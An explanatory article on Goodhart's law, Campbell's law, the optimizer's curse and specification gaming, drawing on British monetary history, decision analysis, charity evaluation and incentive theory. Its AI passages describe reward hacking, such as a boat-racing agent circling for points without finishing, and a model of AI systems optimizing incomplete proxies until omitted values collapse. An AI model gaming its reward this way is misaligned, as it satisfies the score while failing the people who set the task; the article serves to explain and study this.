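# Goodhart's law, the optimizer's curse and specification gaming: the limits of using metrics as targets

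## Three ideas about measures and goals

Goodhart's law, the optimizer's curse and specification gaming each explain how a person, an organisation or a machine can improve a measure without getting closer to the goal it represents, and sometimes while moving further from it. Goodhart's law comes from monetary economics and concerns statistical relationships that break down when an authority uses them for control. The optimizer's curse comes from decision analysis, the study of choosing between options of uncertain value, and concerns picking the option with the highest estimated value. Specification gaming is a term from artificial intelligence (AI) research for systems that follow a task's literal specification but miss its purpose. Writers often use "Goodhart's law" loosely for all three, although their causes and remedies differ.

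### Goals, proxies and targets

Gresham College's *The Perverse and the Reverse* describes a financial services firm that wanted a more efficient telephone helpline. The firm told its agents how many minutes to spend on each customer's query and paid them bonuses for keeping to that time. The agents soon found that they could meet the target fairly accurately. An agent can do this by ending a difficult call before the customer has an answer.

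The firm's *goal* (G in formulas) is what it actually wants, which is to solve customers' problems at a reasonable cost. Like most goals, this can't be measured directly, so the firm uses a *proxy* (M), a measurable quantity that takes the goal's place. Here the proxy is how closely each agent keeps to the set time. The *discrepancy* is M − G. Suppose that both are on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent who earns 90 for timekeeping while giving service worth 60 has a discrepancy of 30. If every agent had a discrepancy of 30, the proxy would still rank them correctly, and the firm could subtract 30 to find how well each agent met the goal. Discrepancies do harm when they differ between agents or grow as agents try to raise their proxy scores.

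The same measure can serve as an *indicator* or as a *target*. An indicator informs someone's judgement, with no reward or automatic decision attached. For example, a supervisor notices that calls have become longer, listens to some recordings and finds that a new form confuses people. A target is a measure whose value someone rewards, requires or tries to maximize, as the firm did with its bonus. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly people or machines select or change options to raise the proxy. A bonus worth 1% of an agent's pay applies little pressure, while a rule that the firm keeps only the top 1% of agents by timekeeping applies a great deal. The rule both selects agents who already had high scores and gives every agent a reason to work differently.

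### The Bank of England and the demand for money

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, joined the Bank of England in 1968. Most economists there thought that taxes and public spending were the main tools for steering the economy and that monetary policy was secondary. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which Britain had turned to for support after devaluing sterling in 1967, disagreed and made its loans conditional on ceilings on the growth of domestic credit. In *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, Goodhart (1997) explains how the Fund calculated a ceiling. The Fund and the country first agreed on a forecast of output and prices, which together gave a forecast of national income in money terms. The Fund then put that income and the expected interest rates into a demand-for-money function, an equation fitted to past data that predicts how much money households and firms will want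 to hold. Finally, it allowed for money that would flow in from abroad to find how much credit the country could create at home.

The method depended on the accuracy of the equation. The Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives* says that the strength of the credit ceilings also depended on "some workable degree of stability" in the relation between money and income. The Radcliffe Report, an official British inquiry of 1959, had denied that any such stability existed, so the Bank asked Goodhart to test the relation on British data. He and his colleague Andrew Crockett published the results in 1970. The relation looked quite stable for both M1, a narrow measure of money, and £M3, a broad one that included deposits paying interest. The Bank came to prefer £M3 as its main measure of monetary conditions, largely because its staff could trace movements in £M3 to their sources in lending.

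This finding offered an alternative to the direct limits on bank lending that British governments had imposed almost continuously since 1939. The Bank believed that these limits made banks inefficient and that more and more lending bypassed them. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could control the quantity of money by changing interest rates instead. The Treasury feared an explosion of credit but gave way after long discussions. In 1971 the authorities lifted the controls in a reform called *Competition and Credit Control*.

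In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, even though interest rates had reached 13% by the autumn of 1973. The equation had failed within a couple of years of its publication. Critics blamed lax policy for supplying too much money. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the reform itself. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered large depositors such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back in a bank. Such a transaction raises both lending and £M3 without any spending. Goodhart's explanation also accounts better than the critics' for why M1, where competition over interest rates mattered much less, kept behaving as the equation predicted.

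The banks wanted market share, and £M3 rose only as a by-product. The particular relation on which the Bank had based its case for the reform no longer held, but the statistic kept some value. Its surge and later fall came before those of inflation, and most British monetarists (economists who held that the money supply drives prices) concluded that broad money mattered more than ever.

### Goodhart's wording and Strathern's

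Goodhart stated his law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary management for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. In a reprint of the paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) calls the experience since 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". He made the law as a passing joke, writing that an observed regularity in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his memoir, he gave a blunter version from memory, writing that a regularity "will collapse" when a government relies on it, but Goodhart (2006) returned to the original wording in an article on the European Central Bank.

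The joke was based on a pattern across countries, described in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted unsigned and that Goodhart evidently wrote. Several central banks had adopted targets for money growth to control inflation. By 1975 many of the old relations between money and income had weakened, as expected after an oil shock, a property boom and bust, and wild swings in interest rates. Unexpectedly, the breakdown tended to be worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen to target. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, supposedly remarked, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

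This is thin support for a law, which the account itself describes as a "throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Luck is a rival explanation. According to the same account, each central bank tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relation with income. Part of that stability will have been luck, which does not last, so the chosen relation would have fallen furthest from its past record even if nobody had used it. But luck cannot explain everything, because it would leave the chosen measure about as good as the others, whereas in Britain £M3 failed while M1 held up.

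The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, supplies the theory that Goodhart's remark lacked. It holds that people act on what they expect policy to be, so a relation that held under one policy may fail under another. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* adds the qualification that people may ignore small policy changes because responding has costs.

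Goodhart regards his own law as somewhat broader, because the people who set a target also change what they do. An authority that has announced a target wants to claim success, so it may adjust its own conduct or ignore manipulation it sees by the people it supervises.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's study of the inspection of British universities. Strathern credited the idea to the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

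The two versions make different claims. Goodhart wrote about an authority that relies on a relation between two quantities, money and income, to control one of them. Strathern wrote about a single measure and the people who must do well on it. Her claim is also far stronger, because Goodhart's regularity only "will tend to" collapse, whereas her measure always stops being good once it becomes a target. A single target that remained a good measure would refute her. The example that follows her sentence describes another problem. As more students come to expect an upper second (a "2.1", the second-highest class of British degree), an examiner learns less from the grade about how students differ. This would happen even if every student had honestly learned more. The grade would then no longer separate students but would still accurately report what each of them knew, which is quite different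 from how £M3 failed.

### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote on research methods, reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes. His best-known statement of it is in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

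Either part can be true without the other. If a police force records some burglaries as lost property to lower its burglary figure, the indicator is wrong, but officers may be patrolling exactly as before. If a school that answers to the government for its arithmetic results drops history to teach more arithmetic, the test scores may be perfectly accurate and the pupils better at arithmetic, but their education is worse. Campbell's own example, school achievement tests, combines the two. He thought that such tests could be valuable indicators where teachers teach for general competence. Once the scores become the aim of teaching, he argued, they lose their value as indicators and distort the teaching. Strathern's famous sentence covers only the damage to the indicator, but her paper is also about damage to the activity being measured. She writes that audit "jeopardizes the life it audits".

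Goodhart's paper is a year older than Campbell's best-known wording, but Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell was first, because versions of his law go back to 1969. Jerome Ravetz, a historian and philosopher of science, had also described in 1971 how people game systems whose tasks are too subtle for simple measures. The difference in content matters more than who came first, since Goodhart's sentence, unlike Campbell's, includes nothing about harm to the thing measured.

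### Selection without gaming, and machines that game

Unlike in the cases so far, a metric can lead to disappointment even when nobody changes their behaviour. James Smith and Robert Winkler, two American decision analysts, showed this in 2006. They called it the *optimizer's curse*: the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. Suppose a company compares ten projects, all of which will in fact earn £1 million. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, independently of the rest. The company picks the project with the highest estimate, which is too high unless all ten are too low, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand. The company will almost certainly be disappointed, even though nobody inflated the figures.

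*Specification gaming* means satisfying a task as literally stated without achieving what its author intended. In a standard example from 2016, researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's own points, which players earn by hitting objects along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few objects each time they reappeared. It beat typical human scores without ever finishing the race. This is also an example of *reward hacking*, the term researchers use when an AI system exploits flaws in the reward or score it receives. Unlike the helpline agents, the program was not neglecting a duty, because the points were the only description of the task it received.

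### What different kinds of evidence can show

The British episode illustrates the main difficulty of studying these effects, which is separating them from other causes. A reform, a boom and an oil shock arrived within about two years, and economists could not rerun 1972 without the reform. In a controlled experiment, a researcher can avoid this problem by raising the optimization pressure step by step and recording the proxy and the goal at each step to see where they diverge. But the goal has to be one that a computer can score, which makes it a stand-in for what people want. The experiments are therefore better at showing how the effect changes with optimization pressure than how large it is in ordinary life.

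Tests of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, can show that a system games a specification and how it does so, often in great detail. They are less useful for estimating how often this happens, because the rate depends on which tasks the testers chose and how easy those tasks were to game. The natural place to study the optimizer's curse is in the records of organisations that rank many options and pick the winner, such as companies that test changes to a website or compare AI models. If somebody measures the winner again, the drop from the first figure to the second gives the size of the error. This method detects chance errors in the estimates, but it usually misses a flaw in the measure itself, because the flaw tends to affect both measurements.

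Unlike the other methods, field studies of hospitals, schools and research involve people with careers at stake and goals that matter in themselves. Their weakness, like that of the monetary episode, is that several things tend to change at once and the goal is hard to observe. The best of them use a *held-out measure*, a second measure of the same goal that nobody rewards. If scores rise on the test that decides a school's funding but stay flat on another test of the same subject, the pupils have probably not learned much more.

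## Why the option with the highest estimate disappoints

The optimizer's curse arises without any gaming, so a few lines of algebra are enough to derive it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) begins with an executive whose analysts recommend a new investment and forecast a large profit. The analysis seems fair, but she is sceptical. Her scepticism is justified even if the analysts had no favourite, because they compared several investments and recommended the one with the highest estimate.

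### From unbiased estimates to an expected shortfall

Smith and Winkler define an option's true value (G) as the figure analysts would reach with unlimited time and money. A real company might instead pay for a $50,000 study, which gives it an estimate (M).

A small example comes from titotal (2026), in *The best cause will disappoint you*, a post by a pseudonymous blogger on the comparison of charities. Charity A would in fact save 350 lives and charity B would save 400. An evaluator overestimates A by 100 lives and B by 10, so A appears to win by 450 to 410. The evaluator picks A, expects 450 lives and gets 350. The disappointment of 100 is much larger than the error of 10 on the charity that was really the best. This is no accident of the numbers, because the following holds for any set of estimates:

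M(picked) − G(picked) ≥ M(picked) − G(best) ≥ M(best) − G(best)

In the example, this is 100 ≥ 50 ≥ 10. The first inequality holds because the best option is worth at least as much as the picked one, and the second holds because the picked option has the highest estimate. If the evaluator repeated the study many times, M(best) − G(best) would average zero, because the best option is the same every time and its estimate is unbiased. In each repetition, the disappointment, M(picked) − G(picked), is at least as large as M(best) − G(best), so its average can't be below zero. The average is above zero whenever errors can change which option comes first.

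Unbiased estimates don't prevent this, because the errors influence which option the evaluator picks. Each charity's estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but each time she picks the charity with the highest estimate, and that estimate tends to be too high. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. It also relates the bias to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits random quirks in its training data and then does worse on new data.

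An older, related idea is *regression to the mean*, the tendency for a second measurement to be less extreme than an extreme first one. The pupil who comes top in one exam usually does a little worse in the next, since coming top usually takes some luck as well as ability. The optimizer's curse occurs when somebody has made a decision based on the first exam. Auction bidders face a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the prize is worth.

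### How large the shortfall is

Suppose a company estimates the value of three options, each truly worth zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The highest estimate is then the largest of three random draws, which averages 0.85. Since the chosen option is worth nothing, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. This scales with the size of the errors, so if the standard deviation were £200,000, the company should expect to be disappointed by £170,000.

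The shortfall grows with the number of options. In Smith and Winkler's calculations, it is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (2022) gives 1.74 for fifteen, and a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2 for thirty. The growth slows because an extra option matters only if its estimate beats all the others, and the thirtieth has a one in thirty chance of doing that. The shortfall would be larger if the errors were heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors were much more common.

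Equal true values are the worst case. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, so that Δ is the gap between neighbours. The disappointment falls as the gap widens, because the best option wins more often on merit. Their paper made this fall look much too fast, owing to an error in their simulation that a consultant named Tim Nieman pointed out to them. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced the figures. At a gap of 1.0 the expected disappointment is 0.54, where the paper had 0.22. The old numbers still circulate, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduced them twelve years after the correction. The corrected results include these:

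| Gap between neighbouring true values (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

A company can be disappointed by its choice without having lost anything by it. In the top row the company is as disappointed as it can be, yet every option was worth the same, so no other choice would have been better. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that the optimizer is not necessarily deciding badly, but that a naive estimate of what the decisions will bring is too optimistic. Gelman and two colleagues had studied a related problem in 2007, in which somebody makes many separate choices between two options and then adds up the expected results. The errors don't cancel in the total, as random errors usually do, because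 each choice favours an overestimate. With a hundred choices between equally good options and errors of standard deviation 1, the total would be about 56 too high.

The curse is weaker when the options' estimates share the same errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option's estimate will be too high that often. If the errors always go the same way, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time and the average disappointment is zero. Something like this happens when a company compares several plans for developing an oil field using one estimate of how much oil is there. A mistake in that estimate would make every forecast wrong, perhaps badly, but it would not favour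 one plan over another.

### Shrinking the noisy estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with a *prior*, a description of how good options of this kind usually are. They call this "disciplined skepticism". If true values and errors both follow normal distributions and are independent, the adjusted estimate is a weighted average:

adjusted estimate = w × M + (1 − w) × prior mean

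w = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The formula moves each estimate towards the prior mean, and the noisier the estimate, the further it moves. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

Suppose that true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Analysts estimate option A at 8, with an error variance of 16, and option B at 5, with an error variance of 1. A's estimate gets a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2, which adjusts it to 1.6. B's gets a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, which adjusts it to 4.0, so B now ranks above A. A could still turn out better, since both figures remain uncertain, but on these assumptions B has about an 88% chance of being better.

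The remedy works because it starts from what the decision maker knows. An unbiased estimate is right on average *for a given true value*, but the executive knows only the estimates. The adjusted figure is the average true value of options that have the estimates she sees. Those estimates already determine which option she will pick, so picking it adds no further bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through the proof, adds that the adjusted figures also lead to better choices. Given the estimates, each option is worth its adjusted figure on average, so no rule can do better on average than picking the option with the highest adjusted figure.

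A reader of Muehlhauser's post illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was correctly labeled as holding 50 coins. The other nine held 45 coins each, but each of their labels was off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest read 60.

Reversals like these happen only when some estimates are noisier than others. If A and B both had an error variance of 4, each would have a weight of 0.5, and the estimates of 8 and 5 would become 4 and 2.5. Every estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards the same prior mean, so the order of the options stays the same, and so does the decision maker's choice among them. The curse still distorts what she expects to gain, which can mislead her about whether to choose any of them. If option A costs 6, the raw estimate implies a gain of 2, but the adjusted estimate implies a loss of 2.

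### When an extreme result is a bad sign

In the examples so far, the decision maker knew which estimates were noisy. Suppose instead that half of the options have an error variance of 1 and half have one of 100, and she can't tell which are which. True values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, as before. An estimate of 4 is about equally likely to come from either half, and options with that estimate are worth 1.7 on average. An estimate of 8 almost certainly comes from the noisy half, because an accurate estimate would hardly ever land so far from zero. Options with an estimate of 8 are worth only 0.4 on average, less than those with an estimate of 4.

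Denrell and Liu (2012) applied this reasoning to people in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Performance depends on luck as well as ability, and success often leads to more success, as when a song sells because it is already selling. Both effects make results a poor guide to ability. Denrell and Liu showed that they can also make the most extreme results the least informative, if such results are hard to reach by skill alone. The best performers may then be less able, on average, than those just below them, and an organisation that copies or promotes the top performer would then be rewarding luck.

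Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, had reached a similar conclusion about forecasters. Someone who correctly predicts a surprise hit may have worse judgement than someone who missed it, because people who overreact to weak evidence make more extreme forecasts and so are more likely to be right when something extreme happens. Selecting more strictly doesn't solve the problem. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and later fall, even though skill in the model is unrelated to risk-taking.

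The reversal occurs only when reliability differs greatly between the people or options and the evaluator cannot see the difference. If all errors have the same normal distribution and true values do too, a higher estimate always means a higher expected value. The conditions for a reversal are plausible when, for example, an employer compares applicants' track records without knowing how much each depended on a lucky start. An employer who knows that one applicant has a ten-year record and another has taken only a brief test can shrink the two scores by different amounts.

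### The dispute over comparing charities

The correction is only as good as the prior and error variances used in it. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 online experiments and selected the statistically significant ones. The raw estimates for the selected experiments were too high, while the shrunken estimates were right on average, but the prior was correct by construction. For real experiments, they propose a separate shrinkage factor for each one to make the results less sensitive to a badly chosen prior. Ben-Haim, after setting out Smith and Winkler's solution in his notes, asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

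People who rank charities face that question directly. GiveWell, an American organisation, estimates how much good a donation to different charities would do. In his post, Muehlhauser imagines one of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, looking at an analysis that assigns astronomical value to reducing the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. Muehlhauser defends some scepticism about such a figure and recommends the Bayesian correction. Several readers were unconvinced. One didn't see which prior to use, and another suspected that the adjusted figures might hide old mistakes, since they also rest on prior guesses. The difficulty is greatest for the most speculative projects, because a very noisy estimate gets a weight close to zero. Its adjusted value is then close to the prior mean, so the choice of prior largely determines the result.

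In the basic simulation in titotal's post, an evaluator compares 30 charities whose true effects, in lives saved per million dollars, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The errors in the evaluator's estimates have a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the evaluator typically overestimated the leading charity by about 50 lives, or some 25%, but picked the best charity slightly more than half the time. Another version made 15 of the charities "speculative", with errors four times as large and true effects no better or worse than the rest. A speculative charity then came first in 93% of runs, and the evaluator chose wrongly between the top speculative charity and the top ordinary one about 70% of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as one who followed the highest estimate.

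Shrinkage fixed this. The weights were 0.8 for the well-evidenced charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative charity needed an estimate four times as high to match a well-evidenced one. The evaluator now chose a well-evidenced charity in 90% of runs and was right in 75%.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that both kinds of charity have the same spread of true effects. As titotal stresses, the weight depends on the ratio of the errors to the true differences, not on the errors alone. If the true effects of speculative charities had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, their weight would be 0.8, the same as for the others. A donor who believes that speculative projects range from useless to extraordinarily valuable can accept the formula and still favour them. The two sides would then be arguing about how much the true effects of such projects vary, which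 nobody can observe directly.

titotal is frank about this and lists other obstacles. Evaluators see only estimates, whose spread mixes true differences with errors, and good data for separating the two tend to exist where uncertainty was small to begin with. Similar charities may share assumptions, such as a figure for how common malaria is, and a correction that treats their errors as independent would go too far. It would also go too far if evaluators had already looked harder at the leading candidates and caught some of the mistakes.

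Defenders of the correction can reply that nobody avoids choosing a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that taking estimates at face value is almost the same as using an extremely wide prior, under which enormous true values are about as plausible as ordinary ones. For most charities, that is a worse guess than a rough but sensible prior. According to titotal, gut feelings also contain errors, so the option that feels best is subject to the same curse.

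A rough prior may also be good enough for the decision. In the example, B stays ahead of A unless the variance of true values is above 24 instead of 4, or the prior mean is above 4 instead of 0, or A's error variance is below 4 instead of 16. The adjusted estimates change much more easily than the ranking. With a prior mean of 2, A's adjusted estimate would double from 1.6 to 3.2, but B would still rank first. The formula is therefore more reliable for choosing an option than for forecasting what that option will deliver.

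Ben-Haim's own proposal doesn't use a prior. The decision maker sets the lowest value she would accept and picks the option that can withstand the largest error before falling below it. This robustness is the estimate minus the required value, divided by the typical size of the error. If she requires 2, option A scores (8 − 2) ÷ 4 = 1.5 and option B scores (5 − 2) ÷ 1 = 3, so she picks B. If she requires more than 4, A scores higher, because B's estimate is too close to the required value. The method suits someone who must reach a fixed minimum, but it still requires a guess at the size of the errors and doesn't predict what the chosen option is worth.

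A second, independent estimate provides a forecast that is right on average, without any prior. The evaluator uses one estimate to choose and the other to predict the result, so luck in the first can't inflate the prediction. Machine-learning researchers follow this principle when they choose a model on one set of data and test it on another. The drawback is that the second estimate doesn't inform the choice, which may favour a noisy option as much as before. Another problem, for charities, is that two studies by the same organisation are unlikely to be independent.

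In some fields, people who already know the subject can supply a prior. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 highway projects that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. With costs the curse works in reverse, so the lowest estimate tends to be too low. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final costs $27.65 billion. They attribute about 67% of the $2.77 billion overrun to selection (with an uncertainty range of 49% to 82%) and 24% to a general tendency to bid too low. Their model treats differences between contractors' errors as chance, so if some contractors deliberately underbid more than others, part of what it counts as selection is really gaming.

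The department's engineers had estimated each project's cost themselves, and their estimates could serve as the prior. Combining them with the bids would have reduced the gap between expected and final cost to $0.63 billion. This is strong evidence that priors need not be guesswork, at least in road building, where engineers have price records for asphalt and concrete, but nobody has comparable records for charities that try to prevent rare disasters.

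GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly because of these difficulties, and believes that its close scrutiny of each charity already reduces the problem. It does discount weak evidence in particular cases. For instance, the case for treating children for intestinal worms relies heavily on a gain in later income found in follow-ups to a single experiment, and GiveWell multiplies that gain by 0.13. titotal acknowledges that adding a full correction on top would correct for some of the same luck twice, but still objects that GiveWell seems to judge each charity separately. If two charities have received equal scrutiny and one remains far more uncertain, comparing their estimates directly still favours the uncertain one. titotal prefers GiveWell's fund for top charities, which is limited to programmes with a large base of randomised trials. This limit avoids most of the curse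 but also excludes any speculative charity that really is better.

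## What is lost when several goals become one number

The optimizer's curse comes from errors in estimates, so it would vanish if analysts could measure every option exactly. But exact measurement doesn't help when the measure leaves out part of the goal or combines the parts in the wrong proportions. Suppose a health authority scores clinics from 0 to 10 on speed and on safety, and publishes the average. A clinic that scores 5 on both gets an average of 5, and so does a clinic that scores 9 on speed and 1 on safety. Both averages are accurate, but a patient who sees only the average can't tell that one of the clinics is dangerous.

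### The rate of exchange inside an index

With equal weights, one more point for speed makes up for one point less for safety, whatever a clinic's scores already are. Few patients would accept that trade at a clinic where safety is down to 1, and perhaps nobody at the authority decided that they should. If safety counted for two-thirds of the index, the balanced clinic would still score 5, but the fast one would drop to 3.7. If speed counted for two-thirds, the fast clinic would score 6.3 and come first. The order of two such clinics depends entirely on the weights. The weights matter less when one clinic is better in every respect, since a clinic with 6 for each beats one with 5 for each under any positive weights.

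For some goals, no fixed weights are right. Suppose a clinic's true value is its speed score multiplied by its safety score, so the balanced clinic is worth 25 and the fast one 9. An extra point for either quality adds 5 at the balanced clinic, but at the fast clinic a point for safety adds 9 and a point for speed adds only 1. The authority could solve this by publishing the product, which is also a single number but ranks the clinics by their true value. A single number never shows which quality needs attention, but it leads to wrong choices only when it ranks the options differently from the goal. The risk is greatest when the index leaves out a quality, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

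### Paying for one task when the job has two

A badly weighted index misinforms patients even if the clinics never react to it. If people's pay depends on the index, they also change what they do. Suppose that a teacher divides ten hours a week between material that a test covers and skills that it doesn't, such as asking good questions, and that the value to her pupils is the tested hours multiplied by the untested hours. She spends 5 hours on each, which is worth 25. The school then pays her for each tested hour, and she moves to 9 and 1. The measure rises from 5 to 9, but the value falls from 25 to 9. If the value had been the sum of the hours, it would have stayed at 10, and the bonus would have done no harm.

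In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed a theory of pay for jobs with several tasks. Earlier economic models had treated a job as a single task. In those models, a bonus makes an employee work harder but also exposes her to luck, and the employer must compensate her for the risk. The models couldn't explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when output is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that a bonus also directs the employee's attention, and may direct it away from work the employer cannot measure.

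When one task is measured without error and another not at all, their formula for the best bonus comes down to this:

best bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort that each unit of measured effort displaces. Measurement error reduces the bonus further if the employee dislikes risk. When the teacher splits the hours evenly, one more hour of either kind adds 5, so B₁ and B₂ are both 5. If each tested hour displaces a whole untested hour, d is 1 and the best bonus is 5 − 5 = 0. If practice in the basics makes the rest easier to teach, d is negative and the bonus should be larger than the tested learning alone would justify.

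A weak bonus is best in many cases between these two. Suppose that the teacher responds to a bonus partly by working longer, so that each extra tested hour displaces only half an untested hour:

| Tested hours | Untested hours | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 4 | 28 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 11 | 2 | 22 |

A bonus that gets the teacher to spend 7 hours on tested material helps the pupils, but one that gets her to spend 11 leaves them worse off than no bonus. The best bonus would be even weaker if the school also had to compensate her for the longer week.

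Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for home renovation. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not his courtesy, care or advice, and without these the job is worth nothing to her. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This would explain why renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common. Commercial building contracts often do, but commercial work is more standardized, so the buyer can check its quality.

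The proof assumes that the builder finds an hour on one task exactly as tiring as an hour on the other, so even a tiny bonus for punctuality makes him abandon everything else. A builder who took some pride in his work would respond less sharply, as the teacher did when she kept one untested hour, and a small bonus might then be worthwhile. The proof also assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus. If he wouldn't, a fixed payment would get the owner nothing.

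Holmstrom and Milgrom cite suggestive evidence. Electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents on commission, when individual sales were hard to measure. The older theory could also explain this, because it also implies weaker bonuses when measures are noisy. Fast-food chains provide a better test, since sales are equally easy to measure in every restaurant. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of the chain's own restaurants typically had no explicit incentives based on sales or profit. A strong reward for this month's sales is less likely to make a franchisee neglect the long-term value of the business, because she owns it and a hired manager does not. But the chains chose which restaurants to franchise, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

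*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI, with the designer as employer and the AI system as employee. An advantage of this approach is that a designer can inspect exactly how the system's reward works, while an employer can rarely inspect an employee's motives. The model's remedy, a fixed wage, is harder to transfer. It works for people because they do some of the job even when their pay doesn't depend on it, but a program that learns only from reward won't learn to do the job if the reward is constant.

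### Leaving an attribute out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when an AI system that can reshape its surroundings indefinitely keeps raising a proxy that omits something people care about. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and people are better off when any of them rises. All of them draw on limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The designer gives the system a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the others, and the system raises the proxy as high as it can.

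If the process settles down, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on something the proxy includes, so the process would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The goal is their sum, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement. The numbers below are chosen to fit this description:

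| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The goal rises at first because revenue and engagement are low and easy to improve. At the start, a unit of attention adds seven times as much to the goal when it goes to revenue as when it goes to diversity. This advantage disappears when all four attributes are level, and every further gain in the proxy then takes more away from the goal than it adds.

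The main theorem gives conditions under which such a loss is certain and shows how bad it can get. It assumes that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical conditions, diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, which means that the more there is of an attribute, the less a further unit of resources spent on it adds to the goal, and this gain eventually shrinks towards zero. For any level of the goal, however low, the system will then eventually push the world below that level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes are omitted and however the system optimizes.

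The result doesn't always hold without diminishing returns. Suppose the goal is the sum of two attributes and their total can't exceed 10. A system that optimizes only one attribute will shift everything to it from the other, but the total stays at 10, so nobody is worse off.

The condition about minimums matters just as much. In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, so the goal ends at 14.1, only a little under its starting value of 16. The theorem guarantees disaster only if something valuable can keep deteriorating and its deterioration keeps freeing resources for the proxy. Many attributes can't keep deteriorating. A website, for example, can reduce the diversity of its content only until every item is the same. The theorem also doesn't estimate how soon the losses begin, only where optimization ends, and in the example the first half of the process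 improved the goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes to the model can prevent the loss. In one, the system keeps every omitted attribute exactly where it was, so any gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in the goal. But the designer would need a system that can avoid changing many things nobody has listed.

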